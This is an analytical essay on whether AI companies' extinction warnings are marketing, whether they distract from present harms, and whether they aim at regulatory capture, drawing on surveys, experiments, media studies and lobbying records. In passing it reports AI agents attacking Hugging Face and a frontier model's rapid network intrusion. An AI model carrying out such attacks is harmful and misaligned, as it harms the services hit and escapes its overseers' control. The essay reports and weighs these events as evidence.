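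Some outsiders did evaluate the model. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with the clearest improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The model could break into vulnerable networks much faster than a person. But as Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether it could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems, which is what a bank or a power company would most want to know.

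In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large and real advance in exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. On that measure it was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. The gain in finding new flaws was much less clear. Organisations in Project Glasswing reported a surge of them, but they had also spent far more money on looking, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. After people called his video on the subject alarmist, Rob Wiblin replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put the chance that they had been at 50/50.

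Anthropic was right about its product's ability to exploit flaws, but its claim about finding them is unproven. The tests could have embarrassed the company and mostly didn't. That is evidence against the claim that companies make up the danger as hype, but not against the claim that the danger is real and also good for business.

Anthropic's next step fits either motive. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A cynic can say that the launch followed two months of free publicity, and that a programme for big organisations is a good way to find customers. A defender can say that the two months gave those organisations time to fix their software, and that Anthropic gave up sales in the meantime.

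The companies' forecasts also seem only modestly exaggerated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and AI researchers had expected too little. Company leaders had mostly expected too much, but things they predicted for six months' time tended to arrive within six to 18 months. Critics had accused Todd of believing company hype in 2025, so he has a reason to like this result, although he also found his own forecasts too slow. Even if a company correctly predicts what its models will be able to do, it can still be wrong about whether they will kill anyone.

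### Which executives give the warnings

If talk of extinction sells AI, other companies that profit from AI should be talking about it too. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked whether they were by collecting public statements from the leaders of the largest technology companies in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

| Company | What its leaders had said by December 2024 |
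|---|---|
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and later said that no system due in the next year came close to posing such risks |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped"; Andy Jassy's letter to shareholders praised AI and did not mention extinction |
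| Nvidia | Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven |
| Apple | Tim Cook, asked about extinction, called for regulation and did not answer the question |
| Google | Sundar Pichai said the downside was that humanity could lose control of the technology |

Lovely found only one current head of these giants, Elon Musk, who had said outright that AI could end humanity. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said so too, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed a 2023 open letter that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

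This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, which is what Lovely set out to test. It is weaker evidence against the hype claim, which is about companies that sell the most capable models. Apple had little to gain from people thinking that chatbots might take over the world. Meta and Nvidia are better tests because both would have profited from a general belief that AI was about to become immensely powerful. Meta was building large models, and Nvidia made most of the graphics chips that developers used to train such models. Yet leaders at both companies dismissed the danger, so either the companies had missed a cheap form of advertising or they thought it would do them more harm than good.

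The table also simplifies the record. A reader of Lovely's article found a February 2023 interview in which Nadella said that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem".

Lovely noticed that company leaders who had warned of danger did so less often as their companies grew. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was upheaval in the job market. Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allowed that Altman might simply have changed his mind. In either case, Altman's warnings faded in the years when OpenAI was raising money fastest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if he had been using them to promote the company.

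By September 2026 the warnings had come back. Altman told the United Nations that people could lose control of the future, and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, weeks before Anthropic sold its shares. The hype claim predicts alarm before a share sale. But the models had also become far more capable, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so sincerely worried people would have spoken up then too. The timing therefore gives little reason to prefer either explanation. It would be stronger evidence for the hype claim if Meta or Nvidia sounded more alarmed the next time they wanted to raise money.

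### Experts with nothing to sell

Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He relies on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a 2024 survey published in 2026. By his account, over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

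Those figures show that plenty of people with nothing to sell are worried. The best evidence on whether they are as worried as people in industry comes from the 2023 edition of the survey, in which AI Impacts found that researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median risk of at least 5%. Because 5% is only a minimum, one group's median could still be well above the other's. "Industry" also includes anybody who publishes AI research from a company, and probably only a minority of those people work at the laboratories whose warnings are in dispute.

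According to a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, response rates in 2023 also differed by a factor of about 1.5 between some groups, such as academics and people in industry. The commenter guessed that if 40% of respondents seem concerned, the true share might be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

Two other results from AI Impacts support Alexander more strongly. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to be campaigners, gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5% in the 2016 survey, when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic did not exist, so the worry probably did not originate in news coverage of the companies' publicity.

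Researchers who put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10% may still worry more about other things. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The answers suggested that existential threats were not the main concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. A researcher can consistently expect AI to go well, worry mainly about misinformation, and put the chance of extinction at 10%. Someone who hears only the extinction estimate will think researchers are more frightened than they are.

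Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

Alexander also names individuals, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. People like these have stakes too, since a non-profit devoted to a danger depends on that danger mattering. But they have no stake in selling AI, so the hype claim can't explain why they are worried.

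### What people said in private

Alexander's other main argument is that company leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies. This argument is stronger for Amodei, whose recorded worries go back to 2013, than for Altman, whose February 2015 warning came less than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. That May, according to emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk was already afraid of AI and became one of OpenAI's main early donors, so this private message was also, in effect, a pitch to a funder. It could still have been sincere, but people can have a motive to persuade in private too.

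A month later Altman said publicly that AI would most likely end the world, but that some "great companies" would come first. The remark is hard to interpret, though it reads like a joke he half meant.

In Alexander's account of OpenAI's early years, Amodei led a faction that put safety first, and he kept insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Greg Brockman led a faction that put the business first and usually won. If the warnings had obviously been good for business, Brockman's side would probably have welcomed them. But the account leaves open the possibility that the GPT-2 announcement taught both sides how much attention a warning could attract.

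Reports from other companies suggest that some leaders thought talk of AI's dangers would harm them. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which reports that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly believed that AI could replace humanity and called efforts to prevent this "sentimental nonsense". Lovely also asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders were serious. The employee, who had discussed the matter privately with nearly everyone relevant, answered, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." This answer deserves less weight than Metz's account of Zuckerberg's request, because even an anonymous employee has some reason to defend the bosses, while Metz had no obvious reason to make his account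 flattering.

### Warnings that cost something

Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before it listed its shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, although the sum depends on how many shares he had already earned and could keep. Kokotajlo risked $2 million but wasn't certain to lose it. Both men had reason to expect a large loss, and that is evidence of their sincerity even if they lost less.

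"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private, where he had heard them express fear. If so, the companies have been understating their worries rather than exaggerating them. He didn't name the executives, and this is one man's impression. But according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), several people who still worked at Anthropic backed his general account, and one of them, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate".

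Lichtenberg also shows that such resignations are unreliable publicity. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", about a million people saw it in two days. Coxon's similar warning passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg attributes the larger audience to the public's turn against data centres in the meantime, which no marketing department could have planned on.

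Anthropic did not treat the attention as helpful either. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson answered Coxon by praising the company's safeguards, and repeated that AI would bring enormous benefits and "unprecedented risks". The company seems to have been trying to calm its investors without taking back its warnings.

Anthropic also gave something up after the listing. On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of development, by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities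 by a median of two to three days.

Critics can easily misuse that estimate, which concerns how much safer the delay makes the world, not how much Anthropic loses by it. The delay may make the world hardly any safer, since Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work both continue. But six weeks without a better model could still lose the company customers. The decision is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a speech, which costs a company almost nothing, though it is weaker evidence than stopping would be. Anthropic also made the decision after it had sold the shares, when investors could no longer refuse to buy them from the company.

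### What investors said

Sincere warnings could still raise money, but two accounts from people in finance suggest that they neither attract investors nor put them off. In September, after Coxon resigned, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reported on whether the talk of extinction mattered to people in finance. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors weren't asking whether a company would end civilisation, and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said they were looking at revenue.

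But Singh also thought the attention was "what you want" when a company is touring investors before a share sale. Axios described how the danger itself could also increase sales. If AI threatens everybody, governments and companies that could once choose whether to buy AI have to buy it to defend themselves. Project Glasswing fits this description fairly well, since organisations that fear attacks by models like Mythos have an obvious reason to want Mythos.

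Others saw risks for investors. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that opinions were "all over the map", and that some investors feared the alarm would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was more worried about an ordinary failure, such as the faulty update that wiped out much of the value of the security company CrowdStrike.

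These are a few opinions about what other people think, and they conflict. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the warnings did not scare off enough buyers to spoil the sale. But the listing doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because Anthropic might have raised more or less without them.

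### Safety as a brand

Warning of danger can also help an AI company sell its products by making the company look trustworthy. Amodei (2024) came close to saying this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits partly because AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". He also gave other reasons, chiefly that the benefits will mostly arrive by themselves while the risks depend on what people do. Whatever its reasons, a company may well sell more by not sounding promotional.

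On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, critics attacked Anthropic on this ground. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than a thousand people have signed, and their views on AI differ widely. They include Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, who think AI will probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company and became known online for wanting AI development to go faster.

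Unlike Newport's complaint, the statement takes the danger seriously and charges that Anthropic is not the careful company it claims to be. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is relevant to motive, because dropping a position when it becomes a disadvantage is one sign of self-interest. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar point when Anthropic amended a core safety policy as competition grew, saying that the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If she is right, Anthropic judged that the disadvantages of keeping this part of its brand outweighed the benefits. Its warnings about danger grew louder in the same year, even as it weakened its commitments.

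The accusers have interests of their own. Some signatories run AI companies, and the campaigners among them gain attention by criticising a famous company just before a record share sale. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center "joined" a coalition in signing, while Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing in the center's newsletter, say it led the effort. None of this makes the statement wrong. However, the statement says the branding is meant to attract investors and staff but gives no evidence that it has attracted any.

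### How to measure the benefit

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could use an event study to check whether its warnings raise the share price. For each warning, they would predict that day's change in the price from the change in other AI shares, then subtract the prediction from the actual change. Suppose Anthropic's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% that an index of AI shares moves. If the index falls 2% on the day of a warning, the predicted fall is 3%. If Anthropic's shares fall only 1%, the unexplained gain is 2 percentage points.

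One such gain means little. If unexplained changes of about 4% are common on ordinary days, the researcher would need about 64 separate warnings before an average gain of 1% stood out clearly from chance (4% divided by the square root of 64 is 0.5%, and a result twice that size is unlikely to be luck). Yet 1% of $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, so a warning could add that much to Anthropic's value without the effect being detectable from the few it has given since the listing. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. Amodei announced the training delay in between, and with swings that large nobody can tell how the announcement affected the price.

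The researcher would also have to choose the warnings before looking at the prices, and leave out any that came with a new product, as the warning about Mythos did. Warnings from OpenAI would make a useful comparison. If OpenAI's warnings raised Anthropic's price as much as Anthropic's own warnings did, investors would be responding to news about AI in general.

Customers are easier to experiment on. A company could send each business one of four versions of a sales email, chosen at random, and count how many sign a contract after each version. All four would include the model's test results. The invented numbers show how the hype claim and the safety brand would lead to different patterns of sign-ups.

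| The email contains | Sales if danger sells | Sales if the safety brand sells |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 10% | 10% |
| Test results and a warning | 13% | 7% |
| Test results and safeguards | 10% | 11% |
| Test results, a warning and safeguards | 13% | 14% |

If the danger itself attracts customers, a warning increases sales on its own and safeguards add nothing to them. But if customers are attracted by a company's reputation for safety, a warning alone drives them away and is profitable only when the company also offers protection. A company that sells on its reputation for safety would do best to frighten people about AI in general and reassure them about its own.

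## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Companies could also benefit from talk of extinction if it kept people from discussing topics that were worse for business. In June 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, said that people who were themselves investing heavily in AI were using such talk as a diversion. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in September 2026, ABC News reported.

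The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms has four premises: attention is limited, talk of extinction takes up some of it, that attention would otherwise have gone to harms AI does now, and AI companies gain from the shift. The third premise is the hardest to establish. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about an AI takeover might otherwise have read about biased hiring software, or about something unrelated to AI, such as sport.

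Critics usually assert the third premise without much argument, but Blake Richards and three co-authors proposed a mechanism in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one topic. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, worried about money and laws as well as public attention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also supported the claim in November 2023, when he warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". His support is awkward for the fourth premise, because if extinction talk is useful to big AI companies, we would not expect one of their chief spokesmen to want less of it.

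In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument from news articles and blog posts. In their version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

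They found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down dangers.

Two examples bear on whether companies use extinction warnings to distract from present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers alleged in a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a company that wanted people to talk about danger. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and a company may want danger discussed only when it controls what is said.

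Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction warnings could draw some attention away from present harms. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction, so people with different worries would spend the same money differently. Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the paper's conclusion because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The critics have a stake too, since many of them compete for the same grants and press coverage.

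### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct test is of individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

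Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing existential harm, immediate harm and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

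| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
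| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they tested many hypotheses at once.

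The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, but there is no consistent sign that they made immediate harms seem less serious. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that drop. The third experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is still possible.

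In the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, which suggests they may not have been picturing everyone's death.

The design favours the finding of no distraction in one respect, because the distraction claim depends on attention being scarce, while participants can rate every risk highly. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks and offered them a petition to sign, but the article tests the distraction claim with ratings. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does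 "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Searches and grants in 2023

Readers' concern is also distinct from news coverage, legislative agendas and foundation budgets. For these, Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, looked at what happened to attention to present harms after extinction became a prominent topic that spring.

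Part of the analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. Grunewald compared search interest before and after the spring, then estimated how much interest in existential risk affected interest in each topic, allowing for general interest in AI. Both columns are in standard deviations, which measure how much interest in a topic usually varies.

| Search topic | Change after spring 2023 | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk |
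|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Of the four estimated effects that are clearly different from zero, two are negative, for subjects (copyright and AI ethics), and two are positive, for a campaign group and a critic. One possible reason is that journalists covering extinction asked well-known critics for an opposing view. But the estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald accepts is unrealistic.

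The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the spring.

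Governments differed in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

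Interest in present harms can grow even while extinction warnings hold it back, because ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles a month on AI's dangers before ChatGPT, 90 of them about present harms, and 400 a month afterwards, 300 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms more than tripled. But if editors would otherwise have given the 100 articles on extinction to present harms, the extinction warnings reduced coverage of present harms by a quarter, from 400 articles to 300. If editors would have used the space for election news instead, the warnings didn't reduce that coverage.

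### What newspapers and lawmakers cover

Later studies at least show how much attention extinction gets, and this limits how much attention it can have taken from other subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles by the harms they described. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 33% covered legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7% covered existential risks, and 2% covered environmental harm.

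Extinction did not dominate the news in those years, but it got almost four times as much coverage as the environment. The environment got so little coverage that even a small shift of attention to extinction could have taken much of it away. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). The outlets' politics could explain both differences, so they don't show that one subject displaced the other. The model also put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, which is a large error when some categories are this small.

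In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted the risks mentioned in 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
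| Fraud and manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

The environment and jobs are neglected, as critics say, but so is AI that pursues its own goals, the risk closest to the usual extinction argument. If one adds dangerous capabilities, a category that includes self-replicating AI but also help with weapons and hacking, catastrophic risks get more attention than discrimination but less than privacy. Hung and colleagues suggest another reason for the neglect of jobs and inequality, which is that people find it hard to agree on how to share gains and losses. They also count a minor bill the same as a major executive order, and leave out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it.

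*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws and other governance measures from 0 to 3 on how well they dealt with 29 kinds of risk. It found a similar gap, with economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. This would be expected if extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, but the average score across all risks was only 0.64, so governments were doing little about most risks.

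Bills in the American states suggest that extinction warnings have not drawn lawmakers' attention away from present harms. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in that year's sessions. They shifted from broad frameworks toward narrower rules for particular products and uses, with chatbots and children among the main concerns. Engine represents start-ups, which dislike having to follow different rules in every state, but that gives it no obvious reason to misdescribe the subjects of the bills.

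Both sides cite California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing to prevent catastrophes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat it as a sign that fear of extinction has begun to shape policy, and report critics' complaint that such bills steer debate away from present problems. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom vetoed it while signing several bills on deepfakes. The veto shows that fear of extinction did not control the outcome, but it leaves open how the legislature would otherwise have used the time it spent on the bill.

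*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk, and that none named Black communities. Most abstracts described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, rather than whom it hurts. The neglect of Black communities is real, but 28 papers are too few to have caused it by crowding out other research. Fear of catastrophe could still have attracted money to the field that produced the other 2,154 papers.

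AI developers' attention to one present harm grew between 2022 and 2024, as extinction became a prominent topic. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers reported in those two years. Concerns about discrimination and toxic content more than doubled and overtook system safety as the most common kind. A general rise in concern about AI can't fully explain the change, because these concerns also grew relative to those about system safety.

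### Worries that feed each other

The opposite of the distraction claim is that worrying about one danger from AI makes people worry more about the others. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The third experiment found a smaller increase that could have been due to chance. This evidence is weak, but slightly better than the evidence for distraction.

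There are reasons to expect extinction warnings to increase attention to present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms could make existential risks worse. Someone who accepts this has an extra reason to deal with present harms. The attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's main example of how people could lose control, was also a present harm. Conversely, Lichtenberg thought public anger about data centres helped Coxon's extinction warning reach so many people.

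Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as individual opinion. Since Biden's order, he thought, campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts, though mostly unwilling to work together.

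Some people who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that arguments about bias have made politicians hostile to AI safety as a whole, or that smaller problems draw away talent and money. Their claims need the same kind of evidence as their critics' claims. Hoes and Gilardi's published analysis does not test whether reading about bias makes people less worried about extinction.

Researchers could test both hypotheses with an event study of Coxon's resignation, comparing the number of articles on each present harm in the following two weeks with the number they would expect from earlier months. They would have to count each harm separately, because a single total could hide changes in opposite directions. For example, articles about hacking by AI agents might well have increased, since the warnings drew on such incidents, while articles about biased hiring software became rarer.

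## Do claims about risk win companies the rules they want?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His charge is easier to check than the claims that warnings sell AI or distract from present harms, because companies do much of their lobbying in public. They write to governors, circulate draft bills and give money to candidates, and anyone can work out who would bear the cost of the rules they ask for.

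### How a company can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something industries seek from the state, much as they seek subsidies. A government can pay an industry, keep new firms out of it, hold back substitutes for its products or help it fix prices. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which people now attach to his theory. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* objects that "as a rule" is too strong. Stigler accepted that some regulation plainly burdens the industry it covers.

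Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained why such rules often have sincere supporters too. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* retells the story behind Yandle's title. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales of legal alcohol because those sales competed with their moonshine. That alone might not have persuaded any legislature, but Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. The theory depends on the Baptists being sincere, so their sincerity isn't evidence against it.

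Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the story to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were safety campaigners and the bootleggers were AI chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he also had a stake in the argument.

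In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle recalled that scholars had used the theory to explain subjects ranging from antitrust law to the North American trade agreement. Because the theory fits so many cases, testing it on AI requires a precise prediction first.

A rule that costs a leading company C a year may also weaken its competitors enough to earn the company an extra G. Compared with no regulation, the company profits from the rule when G is greater than C. G can be large because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every firm. If a law makes each AI developer spend $5 million a year on audits, a developer with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.025% of it, and a start-up with revenue of $50 million loses 10%. Such a rule can help the largest firms even if it also makes people safer. Something similar happened in banking after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which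 were meant to make banks safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that the cost of these rules drove out many smaller banks.

If the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and most of G disappears. The rest has to come from large rivals that pay more to comply.

A company can also profit from a rule that replaces a worse one. If it expects other regulations to cost it A, it gains from a rule that prevents them whenever G + A is greater than C. A weak federal law that overrides strict state laws can therefore benefit a company even if it doesn't affect competitors. Critics call both strategies capture, but a company trying to keep out entrants would want expensive rules that cover small firms, while one trying to avoid stricter rules would want cheap rules that block additional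 ones.

### What the companies asked for

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Both laws put their main duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million.

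| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Supported the final version and asked for a federal law | Asked for relief from state laws in March 2025 |
| Anthropic | Asked for a narrower bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it | Worried that an early version was too broad, then supported the final one | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; its own 2026 draft overrides some of them |
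| Google | Opposed it | Mostly left the matter to trade groups, which opposed it | Mostly left the matter to trade groups | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed it, especially for its effect on open models | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Helped to found an alliance that called the bill unworkable | Supported it and funded political groups to fight state laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticised it for regulating how developers build AI | One partner called it "stupid" | Supported it |

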